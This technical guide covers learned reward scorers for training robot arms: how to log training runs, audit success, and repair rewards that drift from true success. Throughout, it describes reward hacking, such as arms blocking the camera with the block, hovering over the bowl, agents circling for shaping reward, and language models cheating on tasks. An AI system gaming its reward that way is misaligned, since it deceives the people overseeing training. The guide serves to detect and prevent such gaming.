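A video scorer is more likely to ignore impacts than to reward them. If the arm slams the block into the bowl, the final image may look the same as if it had lowered the block gently. Discounting then favours slamming because it is faster. A true reward that checks only whether the block is in the bowl has the same weakness, so a scorer that matched it perfectly would not solve the problem. The reward would need a separate penalty for force or abrupt movement, based on the robot's own sensors.

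### Do better test results lead to better robots?

If recorded episodes could predict which reward model trains the best policy, developers could avoid many expensive robot runs. Lee and colleagues tested this in simulation. They took versions of one reward model from different stages of its training, measured their errors on recorded episodes, and trained policies with each version on three tasks. The versions' accuracy on the recorded episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' final performance.

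This test was much easier than choosing between unrelated scorers for a new robot. The versions differed mainly in how long they had trained, so the better ones were probably better in most respects. The recorded episodes also came from the same simulated tasks that the policies then had to learn.

In the real-robot trials, policies trained with rewards from RoboReward 8B did better than those trained with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. This matches the benchmark, where RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.67 grades and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had 0.91, but the trials compared only these two models. Benchmark errors also differ widely between robots. On recordings from the type of arm used in the trials, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.53 and RoboReward 8B had 0.77. The trials did not include GPT-5 mini, so it is unclear whether the overall ranking or the ranking for that arm would have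 better predicted which model trains better policies.

Liang and colleagues tested how well reward models order episodes rather than the size of their errors. Three versions of Robometer had Kendall's τ values of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92 on simulated episodes, and the version with the highest τ trained policies fastest on two tasks. Robometer also had a higher τ than RoboReward on real recordings (0.64 versus 0.50) and produced better policies in the experiments with the bowl and the corn.

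By contrast, the SOLE-R1 results did not follow the benchmark rankings. RoboReward 8B ranked first on the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, with GPT-5 third and Gemini 3 Pro fifth. But when Schroeder and colleagues trained robots starting from random movement, GPT-5 and Gemini were the strongest of the competing scorers. Outside Meta-World, RoboReward had almost no success, and Robometer did equally badly despite its high τ.

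The starting policy probably explains much of this reversal. In the other two teams' real-robot trials, the robots began with sensible movements and occasional success, so the scorer mostly judged attempts that resembled its training videos. A robot that moves at random produces images that rarely appear in those videos. Nearly all of its attempts also fail completely, and RoboReward is especially likely to give them all the lowest grade because it has only five grades and learned to judge whole episodes.

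Differences between the experiments may also matter. Schroeder and colleagues tried several prompts for GPT-5 and Gemini and kept the one that trained the most successful robots on ten simple tasks, but made no such selection for the specialised models. The starting policy cannot fully explain the differing results either. Liang and colleagues trained robots from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave in the LIBERO simulator, and Robometer helped. The SOLE-R1 experiments included the same two kinds of task in the same simulator, but Robometer had almost no success. The teams used different versions of the model and different learning code, and neither paper isolates the cause.

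In all three papers, the researchers' own reward model outperformed its competitors. People usually know best how to use the system they built, so these comparisons may favor it, though that doesn't make the results wrong. A developer choosing a scorer for the arm and the bowl would learn more from a short training run with each candidate, starting from the policy they intend to train and recording the true outcomes.

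## Monitoring a training run for divergence

Removing the cause of the collapse did not save Wang's dark room agents once their success had reached zero, so whoever trains the arm has to notice a divergence early. The score alone cannot reveal it. If the scorer misses no successes, then

true success rate = pass rate × (1 − share of passes that are false)

Suppose the scorer passes 80% of episodes and half of those passes are false, so the arm succeeds in 40% of episodes. If the pass rate then rises to 90% while the share of false passes rises to 60%, the true success rate falls to 36%. The training log contains only the pass rate, so the run appears to be improving.

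*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used the same relation to study training with imperfect answer checkers. When half the passes were false at the start, average correctness fell throughout the recorded period while the pass rate rose. When a tenth were false, both rose throughout. In a third case, correctness began to fall only later.

### What to log

A curve of total reward can hide why an agent is failing. Wang's agents earned far more for finishing a task than for their predictions, so when they collapsed, their total reward fell even though their predictions improved. On that curve, the agent seems to have forgotten its task, and only separate curves for task and prediction reward show what it learned instead. Simple measures of good behaviour were also misleading. In a replay, 0.5% of a collapsed agent's commands were invalid, compared with 17% for a healthy agent.

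| What to log | What it can show | How early |
|---|---|---|
| Score and pass rate | What training is increasing | At once, but without showing errors |
| Audited success | Whether the arm does the task | Once the audit is large enough |
| Mean of each reward term | Which term a rise comes from | During the rise |
| Spread of each term within a group of attempts | Which term determines the update | From the first batch, before behaviour changes |
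| Share of groups in which every attempt fails | How often the task reward teaches nothing | During the decline |
| Critic error | Rewards the critic did not predict | When a new behaviour first pays off |
| Action smoothness | Jerking, tapping or standing still | As the habit forms |
| Episode length | Stalling, or ending early on a false success | As the habit forms |

The published lead times come from language models. For critic error and action smoothness, the last column is reasoning, not measurement.

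The spread within a group matters because algorithms such as GRPO learn from differences between attempts. A term's share of that spread is

share = covariance(term, total reward) / variance(total reward)

and the shares of all terms add up to 1. Suppose four attempts all fail, with process scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and penalties for abrupt movement of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. The process score then accounts for about 5% of the spread and the penalty for 95%, so this group mostly teaches the arm to move smoothly. Wang's software could have computed these shares but logged only each term's batch average, so the runs do not show directly how much of the spread came from the prediction reward.

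In Wang's runs, the share of all-failed groups rose from about 65% to over 90% in the original collapse and fell to about 25% in healthy runs. Those experiments took true success directly from the game. On a real arm, a sensor or a person has to identify the failures, because even one failure marked as a success makes an all-failed group look mixed.

Critic error is the return an episode earned minus the return the critic predicted. If success earns 1, ends the episode and is the only reward, no state can be worth more than 1, so a critic that predicts 3 is being trained on its own overestimates. A burst of positive errors means the arm has found more reward than the critic predicted. This could be its first real success or its first exploit, so those recordings are worth keeping for an audit. Even a critic that predicts scores perfectly may be predicting wrong scores, so it is also worth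 computing a second error against audited outcomes.

One measure of smoothness is the average squared change between consecutive commands:

roughness = (1/T) Σ ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²

A rise may mean that the arm is tapping or regrasping, as robots did in some of the failed runs by Schroeder and colleagues. A fall to almost zero may mean that the arm is hovering. Logging the measured motion and contact force also helps, because a controller can smooth rough commands before they reach the motors.

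If the scorer decides when an episode ends, shorter episodes could mean that the arm has become faster either at the task or at producing a false pass.

### Three rules with fixed thresholds

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, turned two of these quantities into automatic warnings. A language model wrote reward code for agents in small grid puzzles, such as finding a key and opening a door, and for simulated robots. After a short trial run, a program compared the average episode reward with the true success rate:

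- If the mean reward was above 0.5 and success was below 20%, it warned of possible reward hacking.
- If the mean reward was below 0.1 and success was below 10%, it warned that the added rewards might be too weak.
- If success was between 10% and 70% and had improved by less than 5 percentage points, it warned of a plateau, but only after more than 1,000 episodes.

One agent's reward code gave it 0.02 for every step forward, so it walked in circles, collecting a high reward while succeeding about 5% of the time. The first rule is meant for cases like this. The plateau rule never applied in the main puzzle experiments because the trial runs lasted only 500 episodes.

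The hacking rule also gave false alarms. On the KeyCorridor puzzle, the language model rewrote its code in response to the warnings, and final success averaged 71% over three runs, compared with 100% without the rule. An agent can earn rewards for useful first steps before it can finish the task, and at that stage it looks the same as an agent exploiting the reward. Changing the threshold did not solve this. As it rose from 0.3 to 1.0, final success rose from 80% to 99% on one puzzle but fell from 74% to 48% on KeyCorridor, with at most five runs per setting and large differences between runs.

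No fixed cut-off suits every reward, because rewards differ in scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but turns a mean of 0.08 into 0.8, which can replace a warning about weak rewards with one about hacking. The form of the reward matters too. If the scorer gives an untrained arm 0.05 at each of 200 steps, the episode total is 10, and the first rule triggers a hacking warning before the arm has learned anything. With potential-based shaping and a true success reward of 1, the average total cannot exceed the success rate, so the first rule never applies.

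It is safer to convert the mean reward into the success rate it implies, using audited episodes from before training:

implied success = (current mean − mean of failures) / (mean of successes − mean of failures)

If failures averaged a reward of 10, successes averaged 60 and the current mean is 40, the implied success rate is 60%. If an audit finds a rate of 15%, the gap is large regardless of the reward's scale. A small gap may be harmless, since failures also earn more process reward as the arm gets closer to finishing.

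The rules also depend on a true success rate. If that number comes from the scorer, a policy that fools the scorer appears successful and doesn't trigger the first rule. The rules also miss a moderately good policy getting worse, such as Choudhury's household agent, whose success rate fell from 82% to 70% but remained far above the 20% limit.

### Walking robots have no success event

The hacking rule failed completely on two simulated robots that had to run or hop forwards. These tasks reward speed at every step and have no success condition, so the software recorded every episode as unsuccessful. Because the mean reward was around 2,000 with no recorded successes, the program warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working.

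The researchers replaced the rule with a check on the trend. It warned if the average return in the second half of a trial was less than 90% of that in the first half, or if the two differed by less than 5%. This ended the false alarms but did not clearly improve the robots' performance.

The new trend check cannot detect reward hacking, because it compares the reward only with itself. When Opryshko and colleagues gave simulated robots a false bonus, the recorded return was high even though the robots performed worse at the real task. A trend check would not detect this problem. Detecting it in a walking robot requires an independent measure of grounded return, such as the distance the robot covers, measured by the simulator or a motion-capture system.

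### The dark room warning

Wang's early-warning rule combines several signs so that no single one can trigger it. The alarm goes off once all of the following have occurred at some point in the run:

- The policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, has declined.
- Prediction accuracy has reached 95%.
- Episodes last at least 95% of the time limit.

Wang chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then fixed the rule and applied it once to fourteen others. Three of those had collapsed, and the alarm came 73, 53 and 13 training steps before success dropped to almost nothing and stayed there. The alarm also went off in one of the eleven runs that did not collapse. That agent later scored 38.6% in a larger test, below the baseline average of 44.1%, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

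This record is good, but it comes from very few runs. Three detections out of three are compatible with an underlying detection rate as low as about 30%, and one false alarm in eleven is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate as high as about 40%. Wang never applied the rule to the collapses that finished later. A 13-step warning may also come too late. In the original run, success began to decline about 40 steps before it reached zero, and nothing Wang tried after the decline began saved a run.

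Entropy alone was unreliable, so it had to be combined with other signs. It dipped to 0.095 in a run that was succeeding, and to 0.04 in another just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%. After a collapse it rose again, to between 0.39 and 0.52, so a collapsed agent could appear to be exploring normally.

For the arm, the closest equivalent would combine a process score near its maximum, episodes that run to the time limit and less varied movements. An arm hovering over the bowl fits, but a threshold of 0.95 will miss it if the scorer gives that position 0.9. Nobody has tested this combination on a robot, and the thresholds would need to come from the arm's own failed runs.

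### Signs of instability in text agents

Training can also collapse when the reward is correct. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on text tasks with built-in rewards. Many agents improved at first, then began repeating the same phrases and got worse.

The earliest sign was usually a drop in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In a choice between two gambles, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, and the reward peaked at step 120 before declining. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, both fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. Large spikes in the gradient, which determines the size of each update, came later, at step 90 in Frozen Lake, step 170 in the gambling task and step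 110 in Sokoban. The researchers consider recovery unlikely after these spikes.

Spread can also fall because every attempt succeeds, and the Frozen Lake agent was performing almost perfectly when its spread dropped. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on language-model training runs, Verma (2026) recommends checking whether all attempts in a group have the same outcome. If they do, the tasks are too easy or too hard, and adding randomness won't help. Verma reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve does, and suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. Wang's two healthy runs both dipped below 0.10, so this threshold should be used alongside other signs.

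Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) also found, in *RAGEN-2*, that entropy can stay high when an agent produces much the same text for every task, because entropy measures only how varied the text is within each task. They therefore measured how well an agent's reasoning identified the task it came from. This measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

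### Which of these signs apply to motor control

The spread of rewards is useful for any algorithm that compares attempts, but with a learned scorer, small differences between images can maintain that spread even when every attempt is practically the same failure. A tester can measure this baseline spread by scoring several nearly identical failures before training. If their scores vary by 0.03, a spread of 0.03 during training is no evidence that the attempts differ.

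Entropy thresholds don't transfer well between control setups. When commands are continuous, entropy depends on their units, so expressing seven motor commands in centimetres instead of millimetres lowers it by about 16 nats. Some actor-critic methods automatically adjust the policy to hold entropy near a target, and others, such as DDPG and TD3, use a deterministic policy. A threshold of 0.10 has no meaning in any of these cases.

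The idea behind *RAGEN-2* is easier to adapt. A tester can replace the arm's camera image with one from another episode, in which the block is in a different place, and measure how much the command changes. If the command hardly changes, the arm is making the same movement wherever the block is.

Gradient spikes can also reveal unstable learning in control. The policy and the critic need separate gradient curves, and retraining the scorer can cause a harmless spike. For language models, *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that a growing mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model was often an even earlier sign. Such a mismatch could matter for a large robot policy that runs on one system and trains on another, but not for a small network that uses the same code for both.

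The arm can learn an exploit without showing any of these signs. For example, its policy can learn to hold the block in front of the camera while the gradients stay steady, entropy falls gradually and the critic stays accurate. To find the exploit, someone has to check what happened to the block.

### How much an audit can show

Suppose the scorer reports 80% success. A person checks 30 randomly chosen episodes from the current policy, without seeing the scores, and finds 12 successes. The measured rate is p = 12/30, or 40%. A 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula for small samples) is

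[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where n = 30 and z = 1.96. The result is about 25% to 58%. If the true rate were 80%, 12 or fewer successes would occur about twice in a million audits, so the gap is real.

Running the scorer on the same 30 episodes shows where the gap comes from. If it passes all 12 successes and 12 of the 18 failures, half of its 24 passes are false.

A small audit is much less informative when it finds no successes. If none of 30 episodes succeeds, the true success rate could still be near 10%, by the 3/n bound from the section on recorded episodes. If a policy had improved from 0% to 5%, an audit of 30 episodes would still find no successes about one time in five. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 episodes without a success.

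Small audits are also poor at detecting change. If one audit finds 12 successes in 30 and the next finds 18, the 20-point improvement has a margin of error of about 25 points. An 80% chance of detecting a decline like the one in Choudhury's agent would require roughly 195 episodes before the decline and 195 after. Small tests can also be misleading about an agent's final performance. In Wang's experiments, one agent averaged 49.5% over its last six tests of 32 games each, but its final version scored 38.6% on 140 games. Another averaged 32.8% on the small tests and scored 45.0% on the larger one.

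Frequent audits also produce false alarms. Even with a perfectly accurate scorer, each 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty, so a run with 20 audits has roughly a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating the audit on 30 new episodes before stopping the run removes most of them.

### Audit the highest scores separately

A random sample of episodes is right for estimating the success rate, but it can easily miss a new exploit. Suppose the arm blocks the camera in 10 of its last 500 episodes, and those 10 have the highest scores. A random audit of 30 episodes has a 54% chance of including none of them, while an audit of the ten highest-scoring episodes finds them all. The highest-scoring episodes also have the most influence on training.

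The two audits need separate records. If 12 of 30 random episodes succeed and none of the ten highest-scoring episodes do, pooling them gives 12 of 40, or 30%. The true rate is probably still close to 40%, because the top ten make up only 2% of the arm's episodes. If the top ten were all real successes instead, the pooled rate would be 55%, and the arm would seem better than it is.

Some targeted audits should look at the lowest scores instead, because several false negatives of the same kind show where the arm succeeds without getting credit.

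### A routine for the arm

1. Before training, write down which results will pause the run, such as an audit interval that lies entirely below the implied success rate. It is much harder to choose a fair threshold while watching a rising score.

2. Save the policy, the critic and the scorer's version at every audit, so that there is something to return to.

3. Audit about 20 times over the run. Wang's shortest warning came 13 steps before collapse in runs of 150 steps, or about 9% of the run, so an audit every 5% would usually fall inside that window. The arm can still learn from the scores of audited episodes, as long as the audited outcomes stay out of the reward.

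4. Audit more often when success stops improving but the score continues to rise. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studied language models that could cheat on their tasks, cheating began as true reward levelled off in two models and as it dropped in two others.

5. If an alarm goes off, pause the updates but keep collecting episodes, and repeat the audit before changing anything. Otherwise it will be unclear whether a later improvement came from the change or from chance.

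### From pattern to cause

Comparing the score with audited success narrows down the cause. Reward hacking normally keeps the score high, so if both drop suddenly, the first causes to suspect are unstable learning and an equipment fault. Running an older saved policy helps tell these apart. If it now fails too, something outside the policy has changed, such as the position of the camera. Wang's collapses are an exception, because total reward and success fell together while the policy exploited one small reward term. This is visible only when the reward terms are examined separately.

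Success can also rise while the score stays flat. The scorer may be failing to detect the new successes, or real successes may be replacing false ones that earned the same score. The second case is good news, and an audit of earlier high-scoring episodes will show whether it happened.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Score up, success flat or falling | Reward hacking, or full credit for an easy part of the task | The highest-scoring episodes are mostly one kind of failure |
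| Both flat | Signal-limited failure, or too little exploration | Near misses score no higher than aimless attempts, or the arm never gets near the block |
| Sudden loss of both | Unstable learning, an exploited minor reward term, or a change in the equipment | Gradient spikes or a jump in critic error, one term still rising, or an older policy that now fails too |
| Success up, score flat | False negatives, a score at its maximum, or real successes replacing false ones | Successes among low-scoring episodes, or fewer false passes than in earlier audits |

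## Repairing the reward

The right repair depends on why the score stopped tracking true success. A stricter threshold, for example, can help when the scorer counts too many failures as successes, but it makes learning even harder when the arm already gets too few rewards.

| What the audit shows | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer passes many failures | A higher threshold, a one-time reward or a check of the visual evidence | Missed successes or slower scoring |
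| The scorer does not recognise some kind of failure | Examples of that failure, in the prompt or the training data | Collecting and labelling failures |
| The scorer accepts an easy part of the task as the whole | A rewritten instruction, tested on demonstrations | Labelled demonstrations |
| Process scores outweigh the outcome | Process scores that depend on the outcome | Reliable outcomes for every episode |
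| Reward code pays for the wrong behaviour | Revised code | Extra training runs |

### Stricter thresholds

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to choose training examples for a robot arm. In each of two rounds, the arm made 50 real attempts at each type of task, and a video model generated 500 imagined ones. People labelled the real attempts, the vision-language model labelled the imagined ones, and the policy learned to imitate the successes.

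The vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether an episode had succeeded, so the team counted an episode as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared this rule with the plain yes-or-no answer on 40 episodes they labelled by hand.

| Rule | Successes passed | Successes rejected | Failures passed | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
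| "Yes" probability above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The threshold raised precision from 65% to 83% and lowered recall from 68% to 45%. The sample included only 18 failures, so the false-positive rate with the threshold could be anywhere from 3% to 33%.

Losing a third of the passed successes mattered little here, because generating another imagined episode takes only computing time. After two rounds, the arm succeeded in 86.8% of trials, up from 46.0% at the start. A policy that imitated only real successes reached 75.2%. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy with the yes-or-no rule, so their results don't show how much the threshold contributed.

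A real arm early in training has fewer successes to spare. Suppose it makes 200 attempts and succeeds in four, which get "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60. Sixteen failures score above 0.5, five of them above 0.8. Two of those five show the block held in front of the camera and score 0.98.

| Threshold | Successes passed | Failures passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
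| 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| 0.97 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Raising the threshold to 0.8 improves precision but discards half of the successes. At 0.97 the arm earns a reward only for blocking the camera. A higher threshold removes only the lower-scoring failures. If the highest-scoring failures score as high as real successes, no threshold will separate them.

### Paying once, and paying less for common signals

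Huang and colleagues proposed the BiMI (binary mutual information) reward to reduce false positives in their game experiments. Their original scorers could reward the agent for many steps in a row, whereas BiMI gives a reward only when the score first passes a threshold. The agent therefore can't keep collecting rewards from a state that the scorer overrates.

The threshold is set using correct pairs of videos and instructions, so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, would pass. This limits missed successes on similar data, but it doesn't limit false positives because the calibration data contain no failures.

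BiMI also pays less for signals that appear very often:

reward = 1 − p if the score passes the threshold, otherwise 0

Here p is the fraction of steps in the previous policy's episodes where the scorer counted the instruction as fulfilled. If the scorer counts "climbing the ladder" as fulfilled at 60% of steps, regardless of what the agent is actually doing, the reward for that instruction falls to 0.4.

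The table shows game scores for Pixl2R, the scorer that compares only the latest frame with the instruction. The exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Original scorer | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-time reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
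| Exploration bonus, no scorer | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Exploration bonus and BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI, the repaired scorer, tripled the original scorer's result in Minigrid. In Crafter, agents did better with no scorer than with either the original or BiMI. When agents also had an exploration bonus, adding BiMI clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge. Developers should therefore compare a repaired scorer with no scorer as well as with the original.

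In Crafter, adding the penalty for common signals gave worse results than the one-time reward alone. A likely weakness is that the penalty treats frequent false signals and frequently used skills the same way. For instance, if episodes continue after success and the block is in the bowl for 60% of all steps, the reward for putting it there falls to 0.4. Ending the episode on success mostly avoids this. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that BiMI may reject more correct behaviour.

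### Requiring visible evidence

*Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer that checks the evidence before it assigns a reward. A vision-language model first describes 32 frames of a robot video without access to the instruction, so that it is less likely to mistake the intended action for what happened. Separately, it turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the description with the list, re-examines disputed frames and uses a program that tracks points through the video.

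The reward combines task completion T, physical plausibility P and picture quality V, each between 0 and 1:

reward = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

This formula alone would reward failure. A clear, physically plausible video in which the robot fails completely has T = 0, P = 1 and V = 1, and receives a reward of 0.30. A final rule prevents this by setting the reward to zero if the evidence establishes a failure or if something essential is hidden. If a tool crashes, the system repeats the evaluation or leaves the episode out of training, because a software fault is not evidence of how the robot performed.

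Li and colleagues tested the scorer with two underlying models, Doubao 2.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on 60 clips that deserved no reward and 20 that showed real progress.

| Scorer | Undeserved rewards out of 60 (Doubao / Qwen) | Progress given zero out of 20 (Doubao / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question to the model | 50 / 57 | 1 / 0 |
| All checks, without the final rule | 48 / 51 | 3 / 1 |
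| All checks, with the final rule | 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 |

The final rule accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The other checks still matter, since removing the description made without the instruction raised undeserved rewards to 6 with either model.

These figures probably overstate how well the scorer would do on new videos. The team revised it through 16 versions using the same clips, and the reference labels came from an automatic process, not from people. The team used the rewards to train video generators, so there is no evidence yet on how well the rewards would train a robot policy.

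For the arm, the rule about hidden content would give zero reward when a block covers the camera's view of the bowl. It would also give zero reward when the gripper hides a real success, though a second camera could fix that. The repeated checks take time, so this kind of scorer is better suited to judging an episode once at the end than to giving a reward at every step.

### Examples of failure

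Some scorers rate failed attempts as successes because their training data included very few failures. For example, reward hacking increased when Schroeder and colleagues removed real mistakes from the training data of SOLE-R1.

The easiest repair is to describe or show failures in the prompt. Tian and colleagues tried this with GVL, the method that prompts a general model to estimate progress in a video. Written descriptions of common failures hardly changed how well GVL's rankings matched human ones. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, where mistakes are easy to see. Videos alone were not enough for pouring and tool use, but adding a score for every moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10%. When a robot dropped a wiper in one video, GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only if the prompt included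 a failed attempt scored this way.

GVL, rather than people, produced the step-by-step scores. It scored each pair of recorded attempts ten times, and the researchers kept the scores whose totals ranked the two attempts as a person had. This check is weak because even if each ranking were random, at least one of the ten would match the person's 99.9% of the time. The gain in accuracy suggests that the examples were still useful, but the researchers did not train a policy with the improved scorer.

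In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated failures in a simulator by turning off collision avoidance, aiming the gripper beside the object, or twisting the gripper while it was carrying something. A program discarded episodes in which the planned failure did not occur, such as a badly aimed grasp that still caught the object. Progress labels rose until the mistake and then fell. The simulator produced about 12,500 episodes, and other datasets brought the total to about 26,600.

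Training on failures reduced the scorer's average error from 0.131 to 0.081. The error on recordings of real robots was much higher, at 0.259. DenseReward also did poorly on the simulated episodes in *RoboFailAtlas*, with a progress error of 0.336 against 0.254 for RoboReward-4B. The two datasets define progress differently, which may explain part of this result. Still, synthetic failures are most useful when they resemble the mistakes of the robot being scored.

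On a real robot arm, adding DenseReward's scores raised the success rate from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each result comes from ten trials, so the gains are two and three extra successes, and chance could explain them.

How Fang and colleagues used the progress score may matter as much as the failure data. At each decision, the robot received the progress score minus a 1-point penalty, which was dropped for the final decision of a completed task. An arm that hovers at a progress of 0.9 therefore loses 0.1 points at each decision and gains nothing by waiting. The completion signal came from a source other than DenseReward, which protected the training from false reports of success.

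### Labels for what went wrong

A progress score can be the same for a dropped block and a badly aimed grasp. *RoboFailAtlas* labels 36 types of failure, the conditions that remained unmet, and whether the robot recovered. Its reward model predicts these labels along with progress and success. The reward is the change in progress minus limited penalties for the predicted failures, with the predicted success added at the end.

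The researchers trained a robot policy on five simulated tasks with three kinds of reward and tested each result in 100 scenes per task.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.0% |
| Simulator's success signal | 40.8% |
| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| Learned progress, success and failure penalties | 50.6% |

The reward with failure penalties outperformed even the simulator's own signal, probably because a signal for success alone gives every failure the same value. Most of the gain came from two tasks, which improved by 24 and 15 percentage points. The other three improved by about 3 points on average.

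The reward model without failure labels had the lower error on progress, 0.086 against 0.096, but trained the worse policies.

The labels are expensive because people had to review the annotations that a language model drafted. The model's labels agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between two people. Penalties also carry a risk, since a wrongly detected failure can make a good action look bad.

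A developer with one robot arm and one task should probably collect failed attempts at that task before buying or building a broad dataset. Spreading the same number of training episodes over 50 tasks instead of 10 raised the progress error on the original ten tasks from 0.120 to 0.139. The error fell to 0.109 only with about five times as many episodes.

Failure labels can also help without any learned reward. The same team used them to find the actions the policy performed worst, then trained it further on matching parts of successful demonstrations. Average success rose from 38.0% to 46.2%, but only to 39.6% when they chose the demonstrations at random. This is a sensible alternative when the scorer is hard to repair.

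### Rewriting the instruction

A scorer that counts picking up the nut as success may need a better instruction. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes a method, Demo2Reward, that finds one automatically before training begins. It uses a few demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task was complete. The method cuts every demonstration at every step, so a demonstration of 100 steps yields 100 clips, most of them unfinished. One vision-language model judges the clips. Another receives examples of its errors and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it improves this objective:

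share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips passed

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority, but it also gives a perfect 1.00 to an instruction that makes the scorer reject everything. A much more useful instruction, which rejects 98% of unfinished clips and passes 90% of finished ones, gets only 0.989. The search rarely recovered once it reached an instruction that rejected everything, so the researchers ran it several times, with different starting points and different models proposing the changes, and kept the best result. A developer could also rule out such instructions directly by requiring at least 80% of finished clips to pass.

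Robots learned better with the rewritten instructions across a range of simulated tasks and with more than one learning algorithm. The method also let a real robot arm learn to put a lid on a pot without a hand-written reward. The search ends before training starts, so it does not slow down scoring.

The demonstrations limit what this repair can fix. They all succeed, so the only negative examples are attempts still in progress. The clips can show that lifting the block is not enough, but they do not include the wrong object, a block beside the bowl or a blocked camera. Adding some of the arm's own failures would make the search more useful, and would take little extra work if an audit had already labelled them.

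### When process scores outweigh the outcome

If failed attempts collect more process reward than successful ones, the outcome has to limit how much the process score can add. Potential-based shaping sets such a limit for a learner that credits individual steps. PROGRS, a method for language models that reason in text, uses the outcome to guide how it weights the process scores.

Suppose the algorithm compares an arm's attempts in groups. A simple version would subtract the successes' average process score from each success's process score, and do the same separately for failures. In this invented group, success earns an outcome reward of 1.

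| Attempt | Process score | Outcome plus process score | Process score after subtraction | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Failure, hovers over the bowl | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure, drops the block early | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Failure, misses the grasp | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The subtraction gives success the highest total, which hovering had before. The failures keep their order, so the arm can still learn which of them came closer. This works only while process scores differ by less than the outcome reward within each set. Limiting the scores after subtraction to between −0.4 and +0.4 would guarantee it, since every success would then total at least 0.6 and no failure more than 0.4.

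When every attempt in a group fails, the subtraction has no effect because GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Removing the division by the standard deviation helps more in that case.

A different approach in robotics learns the process reward from visits to successful states. In its simplest form, the value of a state is

successful episodes that visited it / all episodes that visited it

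If the agent held the block over the bowl in 50 episodes and 40 of them succeeded, that state gets a reward of 0.8. If it held the block in front of the camera in 30 episodes and none succeeded, that state gets 0, even if the image looks like success. The reward then reflects how often episodes that include a state succeed, which can't be determined from the state's appearance alone.

This approach depends on true outcomes. If the faulty scorer supplies the outcomes instead, the camera position will get a value of 1. The approach also gives no help before the first success, and a state that appears only in one lucky episode gets a value of 1. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a network has to estimate the ratio from similar images, which can introduce its own errors. The method therefore suits an arm that already succeeds sometimes and has a sensor in the bowl.

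### Revising reward code

A language model that writes the reward as code can revise that code after a short training run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested revisions based on a diagnosed problem, such as a high reward with little success. On DoorKey-8×8, a grid puzzle where the agent must find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3% without added rewards to 97.6% with the revised reward.

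That comparison shows that good intermediate rewards help a great deal on this puzzle, but not that the diagnosis was responsible. When the researchers compared methods with matched prompts, the gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction is needed because some apparent gains will arise by chance across many comparisons.

A search over four candidate reward functions was also competitive. A developer with enough compute for four short runs may do about as well by generating four versions of the reward code and keeping the one with the highest true success. Unlike search, diagnosis explains what went wrong, but a wrong diagnosis can do damage, as the false warnings about the simulated walking robots did.

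### What to do when a run goes wrong

1. Stop the updates and return to the last saved policy that did well in an audit. Repairing the reward alone may not revive a policy that never succeeds. Keep the failed policy's recordings, since they show exactly which behaviour the scorer overrates.

2. Audit both random and highest-scoring episodes, even if the cause seems obvious from the videos.

3. Find the cause on the recordings before using more robot time. Run the scorer on the same episodes with a higher threshold, a different camera or a rewritten instruction. If a higher threshold rejects the false successes and keeps the real ones, it is probably the right repair. If both score the same, the scorer needs other evidence or examples of the failure.

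4. Change one thing, then train briefly from the saved policy. If the run also has a new learning rate, nobody will know which change helped. Rescoring stored episodes counts as part of the same change.

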